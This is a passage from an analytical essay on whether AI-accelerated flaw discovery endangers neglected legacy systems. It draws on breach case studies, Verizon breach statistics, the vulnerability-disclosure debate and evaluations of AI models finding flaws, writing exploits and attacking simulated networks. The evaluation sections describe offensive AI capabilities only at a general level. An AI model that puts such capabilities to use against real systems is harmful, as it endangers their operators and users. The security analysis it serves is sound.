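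In all four cases, a patch or a compensating control would have blocked the route the attackers took. The organizations had between eleven days and several months to apply it. The Electoral Commission's failure easily fits the definition of neglect, while the federal agency was merely slower than its attackers.

### Stolen logins and a corrupted update

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that attackers had taken personnel data on 4.2 million current and former employees and background-investigation data on 21.5 million people. The agency's director told Congress that the attackers had used a login belonging to KeyPoint, a background-check contractor. OPM had been slow to require a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, which might have made that login useless. Patching software would not have done so.

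Politicians disagreed about how much old technology was to blame for the OPM breach. At a hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach Part II* (2015), the committee's Republican chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said that roughly 80% of the $577 million OPM spent on information technology had gone to legacy systems. A year later, his staff's report attributed the breach to "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. CyberScoop reported that the committee's Democrats put more of the blame on contractors.

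At the 2015 hearings, OPM's director explained that some of the agency's networks were too old for it to encrypt the data on them. A senior official from the Department of Homeland Security then testified that encryption would not have helped in this case, because the attackers had valid logins and the system would have decrypted the data for them.

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) nevertheless concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to heed repeated recommendations from the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. OPM signed a $20 million contract for credit monitoring and identity protection for the first 4.2 million victims, and a separate contract covered the other 21.5 million. Congress later extended the protection from three years to ten, according to the committee.

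Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast, suffered a ransomware attack in May 2021. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that the attackers had entered with a stolen password for an old remote-access account. The account was not meant to be in use and required no second proof of identity. The attackers reached the company's office computers, and Colonial stopped the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the Justice Department later recovered.

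A patch would not have prevented this attack either, but Colonial could easily have removed the forgotten account, which counts as a vulnerability just as an unchanged factory password does. Both OPM and Colonial therefore support the second premise if neglect includes poor control of logins. They support the argument about AI less, because it depends largely on AI making software flaws quicker to find and use, and neither group of attackers is known to have needed such a flaw to get in.

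The SolarWinds breach is the clearest exception to the rule that prompt updating makes a system safer. A customer that neglected to update the company's network-monitoring software in spring 2020 would have been safer than one that updated it promptly. Attackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence had got into the company and hidden malicious code in updates that went out from March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The attackers then went further into a much smaller number of networks, including those of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

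Operators still have good reason to patch promptly, because corrupted updates are rare and attackers use known flaws all the time. The case shows that shielding can help even when the danger comes from the maker's own update. CISA later told Senator Ron Wyden that the malicious code would have been harmless if customers had blocked the affected servers from making outgoing internet connections.

### Spread and recovery

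At Equifax, the disputed-records website gave the attackers access to three databases. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to reach 48 more databases unrelated to the website. Because Equifax had not separated its databases from one another, a weakness in one public website put all of them at risk. According to GAO, the attackers ran about 9,000 queries, far more than normal operations would need, and Equifax had no limit on the number of queries that would have stopped them.

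Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic and should have caught the theft, but it couldn't read encrypted traffic because nobody had renewed an expired digital certificate. GAO put the lapse at about ten months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee put it at 19 months and counted more than 300 expired certificates across the company. When an administrator renewed the certificate on 29 July 2017, signs of the intrusion appeared almost immediately. The missing patch let the attackers in, but the expired certificate is largely why they could keep taking data for 76 days.

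WannaCry spread by itself inside organisations, through a part of Windows that computers use to share files. Larger trusts were infected more often. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the National Audit Office that mergers had left them with many different versions of Windows, not all of them supported. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, although the inspectors who had rated that leadership had not looked closely at cyber security. This is some evidence that infection was not simply the result of bad management.

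The health service recovered from the attack within about a week, partly through luck. On the first evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch", a mechanism in the ransomware that stopped it from locking more devices. The health department had a plan for cyber attacks but had never rehearsed it locally, and for some hours it was unclear who was in charge. Many trusts had lost their email, so staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. Poor preparation caused these delays, and newer software would not have prevented them.

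Old software probably did much more to delay the British Library's recovery from a ransomware attack in October 2023 than to let the attackers in. The library concluded in March 2024 that they had most likely used stolen or guessed login details to enter through a server that outside suppliers used. The server did not require a second proof of identity. The library could not be certain, partly because the attackers had destroyed some of its servers. If they did log in this way, they did not get in through an unpatched flaw, and replacing the library's old applications would not necessarily have kept them out.

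But the library could not simply restore its systems after the attack, because vendors no longer supported some of its main programs and others would not run on the new, more secure machines. The library named its old infrastructure as the main reason recovery would take so long. Its research services were severely restricted for two months, a searchable version of the catalogue returned in January 2024, and the library was still rebuilding in October 2024. The National Audit Office concluded that under-investment in technology and security had contributed to the attack's severity. The library put the extra costs directly attributable to the attack at £600,000 by March 2024, excluding losses to readers.

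In the risk formula, neglect raises the likelihood of a break-in when it lets attackers in, and raises the harm when it helps them spread or delays recovery. The harm does not depend on how the attackers entered. If a library needs a year to rebuild after a stolen password, it would probably need a year after a zero-day as well. Neglected systems can therefore carry more risk even from attacks that no patch could have prevented, whether or not neglect is a common way in.

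### How many breaches begin with a vulnerability

A few famous cases cannot show how often attackers use software flaws. The most widely used count comes from the American telecoms company Verizon, which collects anonymised records from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, before the 2026 attacks that reportedly involved AI.

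| Share of breaches by way in | Vulnerability | Phishing | Stolen or misused logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| Public administration | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% |

Vulnerabilities were the most common way in for the first time in the nearly two decades that Verizon has published the report. Their share was 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Some of the rise could reflect changes in who contributed records, but an increase of 11 percentage points is large. With vulnerabilities at 31%, most breaches still began in some other way.

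The 40% figure for public administration fits the argument about neglected government systems, but it may not cover all breaches. Verizon's overall percentage excludes breaches caused by mistakes, such as a letter sent to the wrong person, and by insiders who misuse their access. These are unusually common in government, where insiders accounted for 44% of breaches. If the 40% figure also excludes them, and so applies only to the 56% of breaches that involved outsiders, vulnerabilities were the way in for about 22% of all breaches in the sector (0.40 × 0.56), though this is a rough estimate.

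Healthcare's lower figure is surprising after WannaCry. One reason may be that Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to someone unauthorised. NHS Digital believed that WannaCry's operators had stolen no patient data, so what was then the largest cyber attack on the health service would not have counted. Reporting rules also differ between sectors, and Verizon warns readers to keep this in mind when comparing them. Verizon's summary for utilities does not break down how attackers got in, though it attributes 71% of the sector's breaches to espionage.

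Even the 31% overstates the share of breaches caused by neglect, because it combines flaws that operators had ignored for years with zero-days and flaws that attackers used a few days after publication. Only the flaws ignored for years clearly fall under the second premise. The study that CISA cited in 2021 cannot show how many breaches they caused, because it counted flaws, and the number of breaches per flaw can range from one for a zero-day to thousands for an old flaw. Reasonably prompt patching would therefore have prevented less than 31% of breaches, but Verizon's figures do not show how much less.

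### The systems that nobody investigates

Official inquiries usually follow disasters, so they cover many neglected systems that attackers entered and hardly any that attackers left alone. Parliament did not ask auditors to examine the trusts that left Windows 7 unpatched in 2016 and came to no harm, and Congress does not hold hearings about companies whose outdated mailing lists caused no harm.

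Looking only at organisations that suffered break-ins can be misleading. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 organisations have a serious unpatched flaw, and that over a year attackers break into 21 of those 700 and 9 of the other 300. The risk is 3% in both groups, so the flaws make no difference. But investigators who examined only the 30 victims would find an unpatched flaw at 21 of them, or 70%, and could mistake this for strong evidence that poor patching causes break-ins. To tell whether the flaws raised the risk, they would also need to know how common such flaws were among organisations that had no break-in.

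Unrepaired flaws are very common. In Verizon's data, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's exploited list in 2025. An investigator who examines almost any large victim is therefore likely to find some, whether or not the attackers used them. The Electoral Commission, for example, had eight that its attackers did not use. A warning that an administrator missed among hundreds also looks much more important once investigators know it was the one that mattered.

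WannaCry is a rare case with data on organisations that escaped. All 88 trusts that NHS Digital had inspected failed, yet the ransomware locked devices at only 34 trusts in England, so at least 54 trusts that failed the inspection avoided being locked out. Poor security made infection possible, but chance helped decide which trusts were infected, and timing was probably part of the reason. Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions. NHS England believed those regions suffered more because the infection reached them early in the day, before the researcher activated the kill switch.

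Selection bias does not undermine the findings about cause in the individual cases. WannaCry could not have infected a Windows 7 machine through a flaw its owner had already patched, and the same reasoning applies to the thefts at Equifax and the Electoral Commission. Investigators traced how each break-in happened rather than inferring its cause from how badly the victim was run. Their findings are enough to support the second premise, which requires only that neglect has let attackers in before, but not to estimate how much more likely a neglected system is to suffer a break-in than a maintained one.

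Known break-ins can also understate the role of neglect, because operators that neglect patching often neglect monitoring too and may never learn that anyone got in. Equifax noticed its attackers only after it renewed a forgotten certificate, and the Electoral Commission's first clue was an employee's complaint about spam. CyberScoop reported that malicious software had been present at OPM since 2012, but the agency did not identify a breach until March 2014. A worse-run organisation might have had the same intruders and never detected them, so there would have been no inquiry.

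## How faster discovery of flaws changes the exposure of an unrepaired system

People, not AI systems, found the flaws behind the break-ins at Equifax, the Electoral Commission and the English hospitals. The third premise is that faster discovery exposes neglected systems more than it exposes maintained ones. This isn't obvious, because discovering a flaw also allows the maker to repair it.

### One discovery, two effects

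In the earlier example, the researcher's report let the bank remove a flaw that an attacker might have found first. The town council's unsupported version kept all its flaws, and attackers everywhere could now read about one of them. The council gained only a warning, which does not help an operator who ignores it.

A patch also reveals where the flaw was to anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers took patches apart for this purpose. Greig reported that Google's researchers now think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare versions, patches and announcements than to look for zero-days. The researchers also found that hackers were getting better at using AI to study patches.

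Patches for new versions of a system can reveal flaws in older ones, because developers reuse much of their code. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traced the history of OpenBSD, a free operating system. After seven and a half years and fourteen further releases, at least 61% of its lines of code were unchanged. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 had been there from the start. Anyone who studied the patches could therefore have learned of many weaknesses in the original version.

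Owners of old software may not learn of every flaw that affects it. Rescorla noted that people who find flaws often check only recent versions. If a flaw is present in versions 1 to 4, the public record may list only versions 3 and 4. An operator who looks up version 1 in a catalogue could find few flaws listed and be falsely reassured, even though an attacker could exploit the unlisted flaw.

### Counting open flaws

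The effect of faster discovery on a system depends on how long its operator takes to repair each flaw:

average number of open known flaws = flaws published per year × repair time in years

The same arithmetic applies to a shop. If 60 customers arrive every hour and each stays for six minutes, the shop has six customers in it on average.

The following figures are illustrative. Researchers publish 12 flaws a year in the software that three systems run. The first system's operator repairs each flaw after a month, and the second's after a year. The third system lost its maker's support five years ago, so its flaws accumulate. Each open flaw has a 2% chance of being usable against the system, independently of the others, so with n open flaws the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The table compares this discovery rate with one three times as high.

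| Repair time | Open flaws at 12 a year | Open flaws at 36 a year | Chance of a usable flaw at 12 a year | Chance of a usable flaw at 36 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 | 3 | 2% | 6% |
| One year | 12 | 36 | 22% | 52% |
| No repairs for five years | 60 | 180 | 70% | 97% |

Tripling the rate of discovery raises the chance of a usable flaw by about 4 percentage points for the system repaired within a month and about 30 for the one repaired within a year. The relative increase is larger for the first system, whose chance almost triples, while the second's grows by a factor of 2.4. The third premise is therefore true only of absolute increases. These matter more for deciding where to spend money, because they determine how much the expected loss rises. If a usable flaw always led to a break-in costing £1 million, the expected loss would rise by about £40,000 for the first system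 and £300,000 for the second.

These results depend most on the assumption that the flaws are independent. One firewall may block many flaws at once. If a system's flaws were always either all usable or all blocked, the chance would stay at 2% however many there were. Real systems fall between these two cases, so the table probably exaggerates the danger to systems with many open flaws.

The 2% may also change. If AI triples the number of published flaws but each is only a third as likely to be usable, the second system's chance stays at about 21%.

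Repairs could also take longer, since the same staff would have three times as many patches to install. If the first operator's repair time rose from one month to three, the operator would have nine open flaws instead of three, and a 17% chance that at least one was usable. A well-run system can become neglected in this way even if its operator does as much work as before.

### Publication and attack in 2026

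The number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig. FIRST, an association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 for the whole year, but the total passed that in September (DefectDojo, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, 2026). Serious flaws increased faster. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) counted about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

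A tripling is therefore more than the overall growth so far, but it is plausible for serious flaws. With a doubling, the chance of a usable flaw in the example would rise to 4% for the system repaired within a month and 38% for the one repaired within a year.

An individual operator's workload can differ from the average, though, because many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. A hospital that runs a lot of Oracle software may have seen its workload rise much faster than the total. An obscure product that nobody examines may have had no new flaws published, but it could still contain some.

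The evidence conflicts on whether attackers can use the new flaws as readily as the old ones. The steady share of exploited flaws in VulnCheck's count suggests that they can. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that exploitation also grew by almost 100%, which suggests the same. But the slower growth of CISA's list in Cisco Talos's figures implies that the chance of exploitation per flaw fell by about a third. In the example, if discoveries doubled and the chance per flaw fell by that much, the risk to the system repaired within a year would rise from 22% to 28%, rather than to the 38% expected without the fall.

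According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, half of the flaws that AI finds are serious enough to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own programs on somebody else's machine from a distance. That figure does not measure how often the flaws are usable in practice. In November, British officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discovery, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

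There is less evidence on the time from publication to attack. Attackers were exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days, but that is a single case from 2026, and it isn't clearly faster than earlier attacks. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, examined exploits that professionals had written between 2002 and 2016. The median time from finding an exploitable flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, but almost a third took a week or less, and the developers had no patch or public description to work from. In the older data that CISA cited, attackers had used many of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure.

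If attacks do speed up, exposure will grow most, proportionally, for operators who patch within weeks. Suppose that attackers start exploiting a typical flaw four days after publication instead of 40. An operator who patches after 30 days would go from no exposure to these attacks to 26 days of it, while one who patches after a year would go from 325 days to 361. More discoveries, by contrast, add most to the exposure of neglected systems. AI may well cause both changes, so it could make neglected systems worse off while reducing the advantage of patching within a month.

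### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

So far the calculation has covered only known flaws. Finding flaws could still make everyone safer if it used up a limited supply before attackers got to it. Researchers have disagreed about this for more than twenty years.

Rescorla's 2004 paper considers a well-meaning researcher who has just found a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a patch and attackers go after customers who are slow to install it, which causes a loss of C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no loss unless somebody else finds the flaw, which has a probability of p. Rescorla assumed that this second finder would always be an attacker, an assumption that favours reporting. The attacker would exploit the flaw secretly, causing a loss of C_priv, until it became public and caused the loss of C_pub as well.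 Reporting then reduces the expected loss only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If p is 10%, secret exploitation would have to do more than nine times as much damage as public exploitation before reporting was worthwhile.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that flaws were running out. If they were, discoveries in any one version of a program should become rarer over time, and any given flaw would probably be rediscovered fairly soon. He found no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0 or in three other operating systems. Even when he used all his data in a way that exaggerated any decline, he estimated that finding half of the flaws would take about two and a half years, though elsewhere in the paper he gives three and a half. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all, in which case p would be close to zero and publishing flaws would only add break-ins.

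Rescorla also considered what would follow if somebody eventually found every flaw. Reporting flaws might still not be worthwhile, because people usually prefer a loss several years from now to the same loss today. If they discount future losses by 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cause losses at least 12% greater than discovery by a researcher to justify reporting. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort going into finding flaws, and that some of this effort should go into better patching and recovery. He did not claim to have proved that finding flaws was harmful.

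Ozment and Schechter replied to Rescorla with more careful data on a single system, OpenBSD. They used its own record of changes, whereas Rescorla had estimated the age of each flaw from a database that often left out older versions. Reports of flaws that had been there from the start fell from 58 in the first half of their study to 28 in the second, and they estimated from a model that people had found about two thirds of these original flaws. Half of the reported flaws went undiscovered for at least 2.6 years.

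The decline could partly reflect a loss of interest, because the two researchers had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws. They had also chosen OpenBSD because its developers cared more than most about security. A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox web browser for nine. Both became more secure, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

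On balance, the evidence since 2004 favours the view that flaws become somewhat scarcer in software that people keep repairing. An operator who never updated doesn't benefit from this. An untouched copy of the 1998 version of OpenBSD still contains all the flaws that were found and fixed in later versions. Public records now describe those flaws, so each repair to the current version has also given attackers more information about the old one.

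### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies published in 2017 measured rediscovery more directly. Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection, and the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined 2,679 vulnerabilities in two web browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library. Two or more separate parties had reported the same vulnerability in 12.7% of cases, with rates ranging from 3.5% for the library to 21.9% for Android.

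The studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared one group's secret flaws with those that became public, and people who search in secret may use different methods and look for different flaws than people who report what they find. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to software makers. Their count probably misses many rediscoveries, because few people report a flaw after its patch is out and criminals don't report flaws. It can also miss famous cases. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in an encryption library, within days of each other in 2014, but the library's records credit only one.

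Herr and colleagues had published a higher estimate a few months earlier. They lowered it after discovering that some apparent duplicates for Google's Chrome browser came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

Rescorla's inequality is very sensitive to p, the chance that someone else finds the flaw. If p is 5.7%, secret exploitation must do about 17 times as much damage as public exploitation to justify reporting, but at 12.7% the multiple is only about seven. Over the full 14 years of the RAND data, outsiders found 40% of the flaws, which lowers the multiple to 1.5. The case for reporting a flaw therefore depends heavily on how long it would otherwise remain, which in government systems can be decades.

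### What AI changes in the old debate

AI could raise the rate of rediscovery. In 2004 Thor Lancelot Simon, a critic on a cryptography mailing list, told Rescorla that in his experience people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla answered that the question was open and needed more study. Simon's point may apply more strongly now, because attackers and defenders can run the same few AI models over the same code. If p rose to 50%, reporting would be worthwhile as soon as secret exploitation did more damage than public exploitation. The 2017 rates predate capable AI models, so they are only a baseline.

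Secret exploitation may also do more damage than it used to. In a published exchange with Rescorla, Birger Toedtmann, another critic on the list, objected that Rescorla's reasoning left out automated, large-scale attacks. Rescorla had pictured a small group whose heavy use of a flaw would soon be noticed. With AI agents, such a group could attack many more targets before anyone noticed. Like more frequent rediscovery, this strengthens the case for finding and reporting flaws.

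The cryptographer Matthew Green has revived the idea of depletion, arguing that attackers could run short of usable flaws if technology companies continually use AI to search their own code and repair what they find (analysis covered in Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). This is plausible for a phone or browser that updates itself, but the large number of current discoveries doesn't yet show that it is happening. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to Martin. We would expect this many fixes whether AI were emptying a limited stock of flaws or the stock were enormous. Evidence of depletion would be a later fall in discoveries while people searched just as hard.

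Even if Green is right, flaws are depleted only in systems that somebody still repairs. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it will stay in a product forever because the maker no longer maintains the code. AI can help people find more of these flaws, but the flaws will remain unless somebody changes the software.

AI may also increase the damage from public exploitation by making it easier to turn a patch into an attack. Rescorla had already warned that anything that increased this damage would make disclosure look worse, and said that automatic patching would make it look better. These two effects fall on different operators, so AI will probably make the search for flaws more worthwhile for society as a whole while shifting more of the remaining harm to operators who do not or cannot install the repairs.

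### Old and rare code

Kevin Walsh of GAO pointed out that the effort of learning old technology has so far protected some old systems. An AI system that can explain an unfamiliar programming language reduces that effort. It may be weaker on rare languages because it has had fewer examples to learn from, but an attacker needs only enough help to find one usable mistake.

Reading the code is only part of developing an exploit. Ablon and Bogart list other costs, including those of obtaining the device or code and setting up a laboratory to test it. AI does little to make a discontinued machine cheaper to buy, and it doesn't help an attacker who has no copy of the program.

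Obscurity will therefore protect some systems longer than others. It protects least where attackers can download the software or buy the equipment second-hand, as they can with many old routers and open-source components. It should last longer for a program that a tax agency wrote for itself in COBOL and never released, unless someone steals the code or gets into the agency's network and reads it there. Until then, only the agency can have AI examine the program. Britain's government has begun testing AI on its own networks, where one project found hundreds of potential security issues. An agency benefits from this head start only if it has staff who can repair the flaws AI finds or shield them from attackers.

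### Systems that were already open

The third premise is weakest for the worst-maintained systems. An attacker who can log in with a factory password, or use any of a hundred old flaws, gains little from learning of another. In the example, a system with 200 open flaws already has a 98% chance that at least one is usable, so tripling the number adds less than 2 percentage points. The largest increase, about 38 points, occurs when a system starts with around 27 open flaws. New discoveries therefore add the most risk to neglected systems that attackers can't already break into easily.

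Ablon and Bogart observe that attackers need zero-days against organisations that keep up with patches, but can get into careless ones through flaws that already have patches. Many careless organisations escaped because few attackers had the skill to use those flaws, or because the skilled attackers had better targets, not because usable flaws were scarce.

Exposure also depends on the number of attackers. Suppose ten criminal groups can exploit an old flaw at a small water utility, and each has a 1% chance of doing so each year. The utility's yearly chance of a break-in is about 10%. If AI gives the same ability to 100 groups, the chance rises to 63%, even though nobody has discovered a new flaw.

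Cheaper attacks have a similar effect. For example, an attack with a one-in-ten chance of extracting £20,000 from a village clinic is worth £2,000 on average to a criminal. If the attack takes £5,000 of a specialist's time, the criminal will leave the clinic alone. If an AI agent can do the work for £200, the clinic becomes a profitable target, along with thousands of others like it.

Official warnings in 2026 have focused on unrepaired flaws more than on new discoveries. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the danger arose "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale. The NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.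 Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes Google's report of an AI framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

The objection is therefore a reason to revise the third premise more than to reject it. Faster discovery is itself a danger to moderately neglected systems. For systems that already had many unrepaired flaws, the danger is that more attackers can use the known ones, and a few extra patches will hardly reduce it. In the example, repairing 100 of the 200 open flaws would only lower the chance that at least one is usable from 98% to 87%. Disconnecting the machine from the internet would shut out most of the people who could use any of them.

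## What AI systems have found and broken into in tests

Tests of AI systems bear on the first half of the fourth premise, that AI can find and use flaws.

A break-in can require finding a flaw, turning it into a working exploit, and then moving from the first machine through the rest of the network to whatever is worth stealing or disrupting. An AI system can be good at one of these steps and poor at another. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never wrote a working exploit by itself.

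An attacker who targets a neglected system often doesn't need to find new flaws, because public catalogues already describe ones that its operator has not fixed. The abilities to write exploits and move through networks therefore matter most against such systems. Finding new flaws matters more against systems that are fairly well maintained, or against software that nobody has examined.

### Finding flaws in source code

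DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, to test how well AI could find and repair software flaws. In the final, seven teams' systems had to work without human help on the source code of widely used open-source programs in which DARPA had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. A system only had to demonstrate that a flaw existed, so the contest did not test whether AI could break in. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the mistakes programmers make.

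Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, had Claude Mythos Preview look for zero-days in real open-source software instead of planted flaws, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. They gave it the source code and a running copy of each program on a computer cut off from the internet, and briefly asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked on different parts of the code, and another copy discarded trivial reports. People took almost no part in the search after that request, but they checked the most serious reports before sending them to the software's maintainers.

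In OpenBSD, the operating system that Ozment and Schechter had studied, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, or a few hundred dollars per finding. The researchers also spent about $10,000 testing FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. The model found a 16-year-old flaw there that years of automated testing had missed, though the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit.

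Anthropic reported thousands more flaws that it believed were of high or critical severity. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the model's findings by April, so Anthropic could not describe the rest without helping attackers. For some of them, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, which will let outsiders confirm later that the report existed at the time. Contractors working for Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89%. Anthropic sends its most serious reports for review first, so the ratings of the remaining flaws may be less reliable.

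Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair their software before similar models became widely available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 notable organisations published. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and that much searching might have produced a large increase even with an older model.

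Other evidence suggests that earlier models could already find flaws well. According to the security start-up AISLE, even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program, so this doesn't show that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview. But if they can do part of the work, attackers have a tool that no company can withdraw, because anyone can download an open model and run it privately.

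Mythos Preview had much less success with curl, a component that programs use to transfer data over the internet. The project's maintainers had reportedly already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, quoted by Epoch AI, saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. The result fits Matthew Green's argument that repeatedly finding and fixing flaws can use up the supply.

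### Old flaws in maintained software

AI also found four flaws between 14.5 and 31.5 years old in EPICS, open-source software that runs particle accelerators and other scientific facilities. The search took less than four hours.

A flaw can survive for decades in well-maintained code because nobody thinks to look for it, so the age of these flaws is not evidence of neglect. OpenBSD's developers care more than most about security, FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and the laboratories that use EPICS still maintain it. The mistake behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003 but was harmless until programmers reorganised the surrounding code in 2010.

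A flaw's age affects how many neglected systems contain it. Suppose a hospital bought an imaging system in 2012 that includes a copy of FFmpeg, and the system's maker has since gone out of business. Current versions of FFmpeg receive repairs, but the hospital's copy still has every flaw that was in the code by 2012. It doesn't have flaws that programmers introduced later. When AI finds old flaws in the latest version of FFmpeg, it therefore also adds to the published weaknesses of old equipment.

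Operators of unsupported versions of Java, a programming language used in many government and business systems, face the same problem. In November 2026 the security firm Calif reported a Java flaw it had found with AI for under $200. The price of a single discovery is a poor guide to what an attacker would have to spend, as the gap between $50 and $20,000 in the OpenBSD search shows.

### Turning flaws into working exploits

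Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147 that were fixed in Firefox 148. When Anthropic's researchers had Opus 4.6 try to turn these flaws into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way another 29 times. The researchers tested the exploits only against the part of Firefox that runs scripts, so a real attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other defences.

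This experiment is more relevant to neglected systems than any zero-day discovery, because the flaws already had patches and the model was attacking software that had not been updated. A skilled person could already write such exploits, given time. The experiment shows that a model can now do much of that work, which could greatly increase the number of attackers able to use a known flaw.

Some of those attackers may have little training. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. These engineers were not typical amateurs, because they worked at an AI company and had access to a model that outsiders could not use. But the anecdote supports the assumption behind the earlier small water utility example, in which AI raised the number of capable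 criminal groups from ten to a hundred.

Writing exploits remained harder than finding flaws. In another experiment, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five levels of severity, but took full control of only ten targets. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model took full control of none. All ten targets were fully patched. The model would presumably succeed more often against software with years of missing patches, but the experiment did not measure this.

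Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. One of the tests, ExploitGym, uses 898 real flaws and switches off standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit. Another, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws and leaves such protections on. Switching them off makes a test less realistic for modern computers, but may make it more realistic for legacy systems built before those protections became common.

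### Taking over a whole network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks for AI agents to attack. Attacking one of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers have placed a chain of weaknesses for it to find.

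In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

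Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. They had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and an agent was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates the office systems of an invented company doing sensitive research. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC reviewed its design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in. AISI had three models from OpenAI, the company behind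 ChatGPT, attack the network without human help.

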